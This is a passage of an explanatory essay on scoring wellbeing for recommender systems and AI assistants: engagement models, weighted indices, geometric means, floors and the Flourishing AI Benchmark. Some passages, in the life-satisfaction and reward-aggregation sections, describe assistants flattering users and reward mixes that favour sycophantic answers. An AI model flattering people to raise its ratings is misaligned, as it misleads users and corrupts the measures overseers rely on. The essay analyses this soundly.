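### Long-run use with breaks

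Another option is to keep use as the single measure but count it over a longer period. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) assumes that satisfied users come back sooner. Its reward is a weighted sum of clicks, scrolling depth and a term that grows as the gap between visits shrinks. If that term is 24 divided by the number of hours between visits, it is 2 for a user who comes back after 12 hours and 0.5 for one who comes back after two days.

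Encouraging people to come back quickly can also wear out their interest. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, use this idea to explain why a platform that wants more use might suggest that people stop. Write λ for how often someone visits, z for their interest (between 0 and 1), and p for the share of visits on which the platform suggests a break instead of showing content. Then

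rate of change of λ = λ × [βz(1 − p) − α]

rate of change of z = z × [γ(1 − z) − δλ(1 − p)]

Here β is how strongly good content brings people back, α is how fast the habit of visiting fades, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast content uses up interest. Ecologists use equations of this form to model predators and prey. Visits depend on interest as predators depend on prey, and too many visits deplete that interest.

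Over time, visits and interest settle at levels where both rates of change are zero:

z = α / [β(1 − p)]

λ = γ(1 − z) / [δ(1 − p)]

It follows that breaks increase visits when β is more than twice α. If β is four times α, and γ is four times δ, the best policy is to suggest a break on half of all visits:

| | No breaks | Breaks on half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Visits per day | 3 | 4 |
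| Visits with content per day | 3 | 2 |

The platform gets more visits, and the person sees less content and loses less interest. The gain depends on counting every visit, including those when the platform only suggests a break. If a company counted items viewed instead, breaks would always lower its number in the same model. Two companies could therefore both say they maximise long-run use but make opposite decisions about breaks.

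Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on two real datasets. The method did much better than policies designed only for the short term, and often came close to the best possible result. Real users may not behave like the simulated ones, and the method counts interactions without measuring how people feel.

### Life satisfaction

Economists who study wellbeing often measure it more directly by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Some add up the results in WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is a one-point increase for one person for one year. A policy that raises 1,000 people's satisfaction by 0.1 points for two years is worth 200 WELLBYs, whether it works through health, income or friendship.

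This measure is attractive because a company doesn't have to decide how much relationships matter compared with mood. Each person weighs both when answering, and someone who likes solitude can give relationships less weight. The answer can also reflect the sleep or friendships that a product displaces. If users of versions A, B and C gave average answers of 6.9, 7.1 and 7.0, the company would release B, even though people use it least.

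But a company needs a very large sample to detect the effect of a small product change. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 2 points and a new version raises the average by 0.02. The usual sample-size formula gives about 157,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest platforms could survey that many people for an occasional major decision, but not for every change to a ranking formula.

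Self-rated satisfaction can also rise for the wrong reasons. An assistant might persuade people to expect less from life, or flatter them about how well they are doing. Someone whose independent judgement has declined might not notice the decline, and so might not lower their rating.

### How OpenAI has said it judges ChatGPT

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects time spent and clicks as the main measures of success. The company wrote that it cared more about whether people "leave the product having done what [they] came for". It said that less time in the product was often a sign that ChatGPT had worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

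In the same post, OpenAI said that it also paid attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. It expected people to subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helped them. The post ends with a different test, which is whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

These are three different standards, and OpenAI did not explain how it would combine them. Return visits are the easiest to measure, but they are still a form of engagement, counted by the day or month instead of by the minute. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of the company's growth. Using one figure to measure both commercial success and benefit to users is convenient for a company, but gives it little reason to look for cases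 where the two diverge.

### Value and dependence

A return visit is better evidence of value than a long session. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people come back only if they expect some benefit, but their return is weak evidence of how large that benefit is. Content with a net value of 8 and content with a net value of 2 would both bring the user back.

That model leaves out habits, and even the weaker conclusion can fail when they are included. In Saig and Rosenfeld's equations, the number of visits under the best schedule of breaks is γβ/(4δα). Halving α makes the habit of visiting fade half as fast and doubles the number of visits. The habit might fade more slowly because the product meets a lasting need, or because people find it hard to stay away. A company that looks only at return visits will see the same increase in both cases. How common dependence is remains an empirical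 question, but a company that maximises return visits has an incentive to cause it.

Return visits can also undercount success. Someone who uses an assistant to learn how to write a cover letter may not need it for the next one, while someone who has the assistant write each letter will keep coming back. By OpenAI's first standard, both got what they came for, but a measure based on return visits would count only the second as a success.

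### Finding the right scale

A supporter of one number can accept all this and keep looking for a better one, but constructing it would require preferences that the company lacks. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees that a scale fitting the company's preferences exists if those preferences are consistent. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that constructs the reward, but it takes the preferences as input. Although a few comparisons are enough to rank three versions, ranking the possible courses of millions of people's lives, including gambles between them, would require judgements that nobody has made.

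Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that even if the squirrel's behaviour maximises a single reward for survival, knowing this would not help an engineer write a reward that makes a machine behave the same way. They add that people disagree about what matters and change their minds, so designers are unlikely to specify the right number first time.

When users disagree, the company also has to decide whose preferences the scale should represent. Suppose three users rank the versions as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, which violates transitivity, so no scale can represent them. The company would need some other way of combining its users' views, and the axioms don't determine which one.

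The axioms also put no limits on what the company values. A company that cares only about minutes of use can satisfy all of them, with minutes as its scale. A weighted sum of mood, relationships and independent judgement is also a single scale, and so is a formula that penalises very low scores on any of the three. Someone who accepts the theorem still has to decide what goes into the scale and how much each part counts.

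## The case for a weighted score

A company that wants a single scale can build it as a weighted sum of separate dimensions, as many indices of national wellbeing do. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a count of more than 150 indices of wellbeing and progress. Decancq and Lugo (2010) reviewed a range of such indices in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being* and found that most average the dimensions, with or without weights.

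The main argument for a weighted score is transparency. It puts a number on each trade-off between dimensions, so other people can object to that number. But the numbers are harder to interpret than they look.

### Scaling, weighting and adding

The Joint Research Centre works through a small example. Person A earns 50,000 euros a year and has a health score of 70 out of 100. Person B earns 40,000 and has a health score of 100. Euros and health points have different units, so the first step is to put both on a scale from 0 to 1:

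scaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If incomes run from 0 to 100,000, A scores 0.5 on income and 0.7 on health, while B scores 0.4 and 1. The second step is to choose weights that sum to one, here a half each. The third is to multiply each score by its weight and add the results, which gives 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B.

These choices contain an exchange rate. One more health point raises the index by as much as another 1,000 euros. In general, one unit of the first dimension is worth

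(w₁ / w₂) × (range₂ / range₁)

units of the second, where w is a dimension's weight and the range is its maximum minus its minimum. The ratio of the weights is the exchange rate between scaled scores. To get the exchange rate between health points and euros, one also needs the ranges. The table keeps equal weights and changes only the range for income.

| Income range (euros) | Index for A | Index for B | Euros per health point |
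|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1,000 |
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 500 |
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 300 |

In the last row, A overtakes B even though the weights are the same. Readers learn very little from being told that income and health "count equally" unless they also know the ranges.

The scaling can be nonlinear. Some indices take the logarithm of income, so an extra 1,000 euros counts for less the richer someone is. The exchange rate between health and income then depends on the person's income, so a health point is worth twice as many euros to someone on 40,000 as to someone on 20,000.

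### Three versions, three sets of weights

The invented assistant from the first section has three versions, with scores for mood, relationships and independent judgement of 90, 30 and 60 (A), 55, 55 and 55 (B), and 75, 45 and 50 (C). Different weights pick different versions:

| Weights (mood, relationships, judgement) | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 60 | 55 | 56.7 | A |
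| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 57 | 55 | 57.5 | C |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 39 | 55 | 48.5 | B |

One point on relationships is worth 1.25 points of mood in the second row and eight in the third. It is easier to debate whether eight is too many than whether relationships "matter more".

The company can also work out how far the weights can move before its decision changes. If independent judgement keeps a weight of 0.1, C wins only when the weight on mood is between about 0.32 and 0.42. Above that range A wins, and below it B wins. A company that is unsure of its weights by more than a few hundredths has no firm grounds for releasing C. Larger comparisons can be just as sensitive. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 study of the quality of life in 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 134 could come first, depending on the weights.

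All three scores already run from 0 to 100, so the company might skip the scaling step. Suppose it instead stretches each dimension so that the worst of the three versions gets 0 and the best gets 100. Independent judgement varies by only 10 points between versions, while mood varies by 35, so stretching multiplies differences in judgement by 10 and differences in mood by less than 3. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, A now scores 50, B scores 55 and C scores 52.9, so B replaces C as the top version even though the weights haven't changed.

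Stretching each scale between the best and worst versions also lets a version that nobody would release change which one wins. Suppose the company adds version D to the test, and it scores 55 on mood, 0 on relationships and 55 on judgement. D widens the range for relationships from 25 points to 55, so each point on relationships counts for less, and A now wins with 77.3. A company can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before it sees any results.

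### Setting weights by hand, equally or by experiment

Decancq and Lugo classify methods of setting weights by whether they rely on data, value judgements or both. Purely statistical methods base the weights on how the scores vary. Decancq and Lugo object, following the philosopher David Hume, that facts about people's lives can't alone settle what makes a life good. Value judgements avoid that problem but raise the question of whose judgements to use, which belongs with the case for keeping the dimensions separate.

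Platforms have usually set weights by hand, as X does. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) describes the difficulty from inside Twitter (now X). Nobody could say exactly how much a click should count relative to a reply, or check whether a chosen set of weights matched what the designers meant by value. Good weights also become outdated. Once Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching a video was presumably weaker evidence that someone wanted to see it.

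Equal weights depend on how finely someone has divided the list, so they are less neutral than they look. Suppose the company replaces the single relationships score with separate scores for family, friends and colleagues, and each version scores the same on all three as it did on relationships. Relationships now make up three of five dimensions. The equal-weighted averages are 48 for A, 55 for B and 52 for C, so B replaces A as the winner, although the versions themselves have not changed.

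A company can also tune the weights by experiment. It gives groups of users different weightings and keeps the one that does best on some target, much as YouTube's engineers used automated search to tune their old formula. Someone has to choose the target first. If the target is return visits, the experiment will favor weights that bring people back, even if some of those weights apply to signals with names like "satisfaction".

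The length of the experiment also matters. A/B tests in industry last from a few weeks to several months, according to *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022). Clickbait headlines may raise clicks immediately and lose readers' trust only later, so a short test could favour weights that do worse over a year. Longer tests have problems too. Jannach reports that Netflix has found it hard to trace changes in retention to changes in its recommender, partly because retention is already high and the tests need very large samples.

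### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli and colleagues tried to avoid setting weights by hand. They assumed that each recommendation either has value for the user or doesn't, and that the company can't observe which. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button as an anchor, an action whose meaning they trusted, and used it to work out what all the other actions mean. They assumed that nobody presses the button on something they value.

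An anchor, such as pressing "See less often", helps estimate how likely it is that a user who replies to a notification valued it. As a simplified example, suppose users value half of their notifications and reply to 10% of all notifications, but to only 2% of those on which they press "See less often". If those are typical of unwanted notifications, users reply to 2% of all unwanted ones and must reply to 18% of valued ones for the overall rate to be 10%. A notification that gets a reply then has a 90% chance of being one the user valued.

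The weak point is the assumption that those notifications are typical. Suppose users click on 30% of all notifications but on 70% of those they ask to see less often. The same calculation gives a click rate of −10% for valued notifications, which is impossible. The simplest model that Milli and colleagues tried on Twitter's data assumed that all actions were unrelated to one another once value was taken into account, and nearly all its estimates were negative. A second model accounted for some actions requiring others, such as opening a notification before replying to it. Its estimates were no longer mostly negative, but they implied that most actions, including clicks, made it less likely that the user valued the notification. The researchers then found that people were more likely to press "See less often" after they had opened or clicked a notification, probably because they needed to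 see what it was first.

The researchers corrected for this by making the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had opened or clicked the notification. That required a separate estimate of how often people click on things they value and on things they don't. To get it, they compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones chosen by algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

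The corrected model, fitted to three days of data covering millions of users, starts from a 50% chance that a user values a notification. A click raises that chance to 65%, a click on a link to 84%, a reply to 93% and lingering for more than 12 seconds to 95%.

The result is a probability rather than a set of weights, so it can account for combinations of signals. If someone opens a notification from their phone's home screen and is then active in the app for many minutes, that implies a 91% chance of value. The same activity after a click inside the app implies only a 64% chance, probably because the person was already there for other reasons. A weighted sum would add the same amount for the extra minutes in both cases.

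In the model, a retweet is also stronger evidence of value than a reply, but X's published formula gives a reply five times the weight of a repost (the current name for a retweet). The comparison is rough, because the model covers notifications from several years earlier and X may want replies for reasons besides their value to the reader. Still, it shows that an action's weight in a ranking formula need not reflect how strongly the action indicates value.

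Milli and colleagues checked whether the model's estimates made sense together, for instance that a like counts for more than a click. They chose not to judge the model by engagement, because they expected engagement to differ from value, and they left comparisons with survey answers for later. Their check gives limited support, because a model can rank the signals plausibly and still be wrong about the size of each effect. They also warn that the comparison with random notifications could mislead if the algorithm had been trained to get clicks, because people might then click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

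The method also depends on the anchor. Users press the like button to bookmark a post or to end a conversation, so a like would have been a poor anchor. And even an accurate model would measure only whether someone valued a notification, which is much narrower than wellbeing, because a person can value every notification that keeps them up past midnight.

### Asking people to choose between lives

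Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, estimated weights for different aspects of wellbeing. They compiled 136 aspects from philosophy, psychology and economics, then asked more than 4,600 Americans to make hypothetical choices. Each question offered two options that would lead to different lives over the next four years. Option 1 might rate "much higher" on health and Option 2 "somewhat higher" on freedom of choice, with everything else equal. People answered on a six-point scale from "much prefer Option 1" to "much prefer Option 2".

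A computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of each aspect with a regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit the answers:

preference = constant + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + error

Here d is the difference between the options on one aspect, and w is the weight to estimate. Both preferences and differences run from −1 to 1. A weight of 0.46 means that moving an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifts the average preference by 46% of the scale.

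| Aspect, for personal choices | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family | 0.46 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by one's values | 0.40 |
| A life that has meaning and value | 0.32 |
| Feeling that what one does is worthwhile | 0.28 |
| Not feeling stressed | 0.25 |
| Not feeling anxious | 0.13 |

An improvement in meaning is therefore worth about two and a half times an improvement in anxiety described in the same way. How happy people feel is the kind of thing an assistant could most easily influence during a conversation, but it ranked 39th of the 108 aspects in the main ranking. Life satisfaction came 11th, behind several aspects of family, health and security.

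A company could not copy these weights directly into its formula, because it would face the problem of scaling again. The survey expressed differences in words, so "much higher" on relationships might mean 10 points on the company's scale or 40. The researchers describe an ideal survey that would avoid this by first asking people for their current scores and then offering small changes in the same units.

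Another difficulty is that wellbeing, life satisfaction and happiness overlap, so a score that includes all three counts the shared part more than once. Benjamin and colleagues propose a test for this. If people treat an improvement in life satisfaction as worth 3, an improvement in feeling worthwhile as worth 3, and both together as worth 4, then the two share 2, which the score should count only once. They worked out the theory behind the test but did not run it.

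People may also choose differently in real life than they do in imaginary choices. Social status and power over other people ranked lowest, although much other research suggests people care about their relative position. Respondents may have described the preferences they would like to have. Benjamin and colleagues argue that such considered preferences might be a better guide to welfare than everyday behaviour. Their argument is close to the view that the reflective self is the real one, and it has the same weakness, because people may neglect feelings when they reason about their lives.

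Their weights also hold only for small changes. Most people value a gain in something more when they have little of it, so the weights shift as their lives change. Suppose users now have version B's scores of 55 on everything, and a survey finds that they care equally about all three dimensions at this point. Moving them to version A raises the equal-weighted score from 55 to 60. But the weights were measured at 55, and relationships would fall to 30, where each lost point probably matters more. Benjamin and colleagues show that, if people prefer balanced combinations to extreme ones, a fall in the score reliably means that someone is worse off. A rise after a large change could mean that the person is better or worse off.

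A single set of weights also hides differences between people. Rankings in the survey were broadly similar across groups, but having many options in life and the freedom to choose among them came 5th for people over 45 and 35th for younger people. The Joint Research Centre describes a method called equivalent income, which uses each person's own exchange rate. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with perfect health, they would consider as good as their present life. If person A from the earlier example would give up 1,000 euros for each missing health point, A's equivalent income is 20,000 euros, below B's 40,000. If A would give up only 200, it is 44,000, and A is better off than B. To use this method, a company would need to know every user's exchange rate, which requires far more data than a shared set of weights.

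### Adding up rewards in assistant training

Developers who train an assistant on several reward signals go through the same steps, often with more complicated scales. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness from −10 to 10 and another scores honesty from 0 to 1. A candid answer gets 4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for honesty, and a flattering one gets 5 and 0.3. If the developer adds the raw scores, the flattering answer scores higher, 5.3 to 4.9. Honesty has almost no influence because its scores can differ by at most one point, while helpfulness scores can differ by 20.

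A common remedy is to divide each score by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 4 and honesty has one of 0.2, the candid answer now wins, with a total of 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 against 1.25 + 1.5 = 2.75 for the flattering one.

But standard deviations change during training. Once the assistant gives honest answers almost every time, the standard deviation for honesty might fall from 0.2 to 0.02. If the developer keeps dividing by the current standard deviation, each point of honesty counts for ten times as much as before, and training may reward tiny differences that are only noise in the reward model. Dividing by the original standard deviation avoids this, but the scale may no longer suit the answers the assistant gives.

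The order of adding and scaling can matter too. Some training methods have the assistant answer each prompt several times, then scale each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose there are two answers per prompt and two tests, correctness and safety, each worth one point. On one prompt, the first answer fails both tests and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. On another, the first answer fails both and the second passes only correctness, so the totals are 0 and 1. Scaling turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the assistant gets the same reward for passing one test as for passing two. If the developer scales each test separately and then adds the results, the pairs become −2 and +2 for the first prompt and −1 and +1 for the second, which preserves the difference.

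Adding a new signal can also change the influence of the old ones. Suppose a candid answer leads a flattering one by 1 point on the existing signals, but the flattering answer leads by 3 points on predicted thumbs-up ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer gains 0.6 points and the candid answer still scores higher. If the weight is 0.4, the flattering answer gains 1.2 points and scores higher, even though the weights on the existing signals haven't changed. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new signal based on thumbs ratings helped weaken the one that had limited sycophancy. This kind of arithmetic may explain why, but the company did not publish its weights.

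### Balanced options that no weights select

Some options can't win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a company scores three versions on only mood and relationships. The first gets 90 and 10, the second 10 and 90, and the third 45 and 45. All three are Pareto-optimal, since each beats every other version on at least one dimension, but the third always has a lower weighted score than at least one of the other two.

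If mood has weight w and relationships 1 − w, the totals are:

- first version: 10 + 80w
- second version: 90 − 80w
- third version: 45.

The first two totals always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The third version, which is the balanced one, therefore loses for every value of w. If w is slightly above one half, the company releases the version that is terrible for relationships, and if w is slightly below, the one that is terrible for mood.

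The third version loses because a mixture of the other two beats it. If half the users get the first version and half get the second, the average scores are 50 and 50, which are better than the third version's 45 and 45. A balanced version that scored 55 on both would win for any w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Whether this is a fault depends on whether each person experiences the average. A feed can show the same person some posts that lift their mood and others that bring them closer to friends, and the mixture might give that person 50 on both. But if each user gets only one version of an assistant, half the users score 10 for relationships, the other half score 10 for mood, and nobody scores 50 on both. A company that cares only about averages across its users can accept this, but one that cares about how each person's life goes has reason to prefer the third version.

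The blind spot comes from adding the raw scores. If the company first takes the square root of each score, so that each extra point counts for less, equal weights give the first two versions about 12.6 each and the third 13.4. The company can therefore still use a sum, but without a fixed exchange rate between the scores. The geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, has a similar effect and is one way to limit how far a high score can offset a low one.

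### Return on Flourishing

The proposal for AI that Ruan and colleagues published in August 2026 shows how hard it is to use a weighted sum while rejecting what it permits. They score flourishing on physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing, multiply each score by a weight that reflects society's preferences, and add the results. A second set of weights can then give more importance to some people than to others, for instance to those who are worse off. Return on Flourishing compares the outcome with the cost:

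Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing / resources invested

Suppose users now have version B, and the company gives equal weights to mood, relationships and independent judgement. Moving to A raises flourishing by 5 points and costs a million euros, a return of 5 points per million. Moving to C raises it by 1.67 points and costs 200,000 euros, a return of 8.3 points per million. C has the higher return, although A produces the larger gain. Choosing C makes sense if the company can spend the remaining 800,000 euros equally well elsewhere, but the ratio can mislead if the company is only choosing between versions.

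Both calculations let mood pay for relationships. Ruan and colleagues do not want this, and they treat a positive return as necessary but insufficient. They say a company should ordinarily approve or expand an AI project only if:

- its return is positive compared with what would have happened without it
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance
- no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss
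- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures, time periods and assumptions about what caused the change
- it does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

In an invented example of the rule, a firm introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the project makes money, but workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. In an ordinary business case, this would count as a success. Under the proposed rule, the firm would have to redesign the project, perhaps by offering retraining or sharing the gains through better pay, and then test it again.

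When these conditions are applied to the assistant, version A fails if the threshold for relationships is 40, because it scores 30. Version C passes that test, and with equal weights it also has a positive return. But with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, moving from B to C lowers the total from 55 to 48.5. If the company considers those weights reasonable, C fails too, and users stay with B, which the equal-weighted sum ranked last.

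The proposal doesn't carry these protections into its formula for training AI. There, the objective is

R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit, engagement or another conventional target, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. The formula has no thresholds, so enough profit can make up for any loss of flourishing, and gains on one dimension of flourishing can make up for losses on another. Ruan and colleagues expect β to rise towards 1 as AI makes goods abundant. But they do not say what happens to α, and flourishing dominates the objective only if α becomes small relative to it, given the scales of the two quantities.

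They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they say the framework is not ready to serve as a reward function on its own. Their conditions are for people deciding whether to deploy a system, so if a system were trained on R, the conditions would be applied only when someone inspected the result.

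## The case for limits on offsetting

Version A of the invented assistant scores 90 for mood and 30 for relationships. An equal-weighted sum still ranks it first, because a point gained in mood makes up for a point lost in relationships, however low the relationships score already is. Supporters of limits on offsetting accept that a company has to trade one dimension against another, but they argue that past some point no gain elsewhere should make up for the loss.

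One argument comes from the definition of flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. Someone whose friendships have collapsed is not in that state, however cheerful they feel. Another comes from Goodhart's law. If flattery has pushed A's measured mood up to 90 when users' real mood is 60, the error adds 10 points to A's average. If only the lowest score counted, the error would add nothing.

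### From the arithmetic mean to the minimum

Among the common rules, the arithmetic mean (a weighted sum with equal weights) allows the most offsetting. The geometric mean allows less. It multiplies the scores and takes a root (the cube root for three scores), so version A gets the cube root of 90 × 30 × 60, or 54.5. Equal percentage changes count equally, so halving one score cancels the benefit of doubling another. At A's scores, one point on relationships counts as much as three on mood, since 1 is the same share of 30 as 3 is of 90. At B's scores of 55 on everything, a point counts the same on every measure. The minimum takes the lowest score as the total and allows no offsetting.

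| Rule | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 55 | 56.7 | A |
| Geometric mean | 54.5 | 55 | 55.3 | C |
| Minimum | 30 | 55 | 45 | B |

Each rule picks a different version, though C leads by only 0.3 points under the geometric mean. All three rules belong to one family of averages:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + x₃ᵖ) / 3)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. C scores highest only when p is between about −0.2 and 0.2. A company that wants to limit offsetting "somewhat" therefore has to decide fairly precisely how much to limit it before it can justify releasing C.

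The minimum is simple, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A version that scored 31 on all three dimensions would beat A, although it is 59 points worse on mood and only one point better on relationships. The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If all three true scores are 55 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of the three will average about 51, and adding more dimensions lowers it further.

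Some developers use the minimum in training. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for models that play characters. Each response gets 1 or 0 for format, length and novelty, and the lowest of the three scores becomes the reward. With pass-or-fail checks, the minimum and the geometric mean give the same result, and a response that fails one check scores no better than one that fails all three. This works for requirements that a response either meets or breaks, but the quality of a person's relationships varies by degree, so a company would first have to choose a pass mark.

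### Floors

A pass mark of this kind is called a floor. The company removes every version that scores below it, then compares the rest by any rule it likes. With a floor of 40 on relationships, the company removes A and, using the arithmetic mean, chooses C over B. It can still trade mood against relationships, as long as the relationships score stays at 40 or above.

The level of the floor can determine which version wins, just as a weight can. If the company ranks the passing versions by arithmetic mean, A wins with a floor of 30 or lower, C wins with a floor above 30 and up to 45, and B wins with a floor above 45 and up to 55. Above 55, no version passes. Even if the company is unsure whether the right floor is 35 or 55, it can reject A, which fails at both.

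Setting a minimum score for every dimension makes small differences near that minimum decisive. If the minimum is 40, a version that scores 95, 39 and 95 fails, while one that scores 41 on everything passes. If the scores have a margin of error of a few points, chance may determine which versions pass.

A company also has to decide whose score the floor applies to. An average of 40 on relationships could mean that everyone scores 40, or that half of users score 60 and the other half 20. If the company wants to keep any user's friendships from collapsing, it needs a limit on how many people fall below some level, and enough data on individuals to check.

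### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

The Flourishing AI Benchmark is the most developed attempt to apply a geometric mean to AI and wellbeing. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues published it in July 2025 in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. In *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs Across Key Dimensions*, Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, describes itself as a technology platform for the "faith ecosystem".

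Six of the benchmark's seven dimensions are VanderWeele's domains. Hilliard and colleagues added the seventh, faith and spirituality, after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active faith tend to flourish more widely. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, alongside family, work and education, and not as a component of it. The Barna finding fits his view equally well, since a pathway to flourishing would show the same correlation.

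More than three-quarters of the 1,229 questions have a fixed correct answer, and most of these come from existing tests of moral judgement, philosophy, medicine and other subjects. The rest ask for free-text advice, for example on how to tell whether one is isolating oneself too much. Language models judge the free-text answers, each playing an expert in one dimension. A judge first decides whether an answer is relevant to its dimension, so advice on retirement savings that mentions talking to one's family also gets a score for relationships.

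The judges answer 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response is actionable, and each "yes" adds or subtracts points. The highest possible total is 32.5. A response that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, so its good qualities cannot offset the harm. Negative totals become zero, and the scoring formula rescales the others to 0–100. An answer that is useless because it declines to help also scores zero, so the scoring does not distinguish a needless refusal from harmful advice.

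Each model gets three results per dimension: the percentage of fixed-answer questions it got right, its average score on the free-text questions written for that dimension, and its average score on relevant answers to questions from other dimensions. The dimension score is the geometric mean of these three results, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

The benchmark therefore limits offsetting between dimensions and between the three kinds of result, but not between answers. Within each kind, it uses an ordinary average, so a model that gives nineteen answers scoring 80 and one harmful answer scoring zero gets 76, the same as a model whose twenty answers all score 76.

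Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72, and Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B scored lowest, with 44. None reached the target of 90, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. Average scores by dimension ranged from 35 for faith to 81 for finances. One of the judges was an OpenAI model, and the researchers note that evidence on whether models favour models from their own family is mixed.

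Readers can use the published table to recalculate o3's total under other rules. o3 scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health.

| Calculation for o3 | Total |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of all seven dimensions | 71.6 |
| Arithmetic mean of all seven dimensions | 73.4 |
| Geometric mean without faith | 78.0 |
| Minimum | 43 |

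Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean raises o3's total by less than 2 points, while dropping the faith dimension raises it by more than 6. For o3, the choice of dimensions therefore mattered more than the choice between the two averages. Using the minimum instead would have had a much larger effect. Faith was the lowest dimension for all 28 models, so every model's total would have been its faith score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tied for seventh place on the rounded totals, would have come second.

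The averaging rule matters more for models with uneven results. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 85 and 82 on the two free-text measures of character but answered only 6% of the fixed-answer questions correctly. Its character score was 34, whereas an arithmetic mean would have been about 58. Using arithmetic means throughout would have raised its overall score from 53 to about 61.

That 6% is probably weak evidence about the model's character. The example question that Hilliard and colleagues print has four options, so guessing should get about 25% right. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the format or the marking. Under a rule that stops good scores from offsetting a bad one, accurate measurements can't offset a faulty one either. The geometric mean reduces the effect of an inflated high score but increases the effect of an error in a low score.

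The geometric mean still lets strength in one dimension offset weakness in another. Gloo and its collaborators also overstate its effect in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), which says it ensures that strength in one dimension "cannot compensate for weakness in another". If a model's faith score falls from 47.3 to 43 and its finance score rises from 80 to 88, the total does not change. Only the minimum or a floor prevents such an exchange.

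The 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Human reviewers found that the benchmark relied too heavily on fixed-answer questions, and by December 2025 it had 807 questions. By then, o3's score had risen to 84. Some of the rise in scores must come from changes to the benchmark, because Llama 4 Maverick went from 59 to 74 even though Meta has published its parameters and the model should not change. The average for faith rose from 35 to 79, although the two editions also covered different sets of models.

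The latest edition, Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (June 2026), covers 36 models, and the top models score 83 or 84. It shows that scores can change even when the questions stay the same. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer character questions fell from 83% to 37% in about six months. The judge model for faith also rated 39% of another model's answers as relevant, up from 24%. Gloo could not explain the change in the judge and noted that it has no control over changes to its judge models.

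A companion version of the benchmark keeps the questions and the geometric mean, but its judges play Christian experts and reward answers grounded in Christian teaching. In Skytland and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, this change in what counts as a good answer lowered the average total by 17 points, from 78 to 61, many times the drop that the geometric mean caused in o3's score. Both versions rate single answers and don't follow the people who receive the advice. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a study over time could show whether those people flourish.

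### Limits that hold during training

A floor applied to finished versions of an assistant comes too late to shape how the assistant learns. Developers can instead build a limit into training with constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises one reward while keeping other measures above or below set levels.

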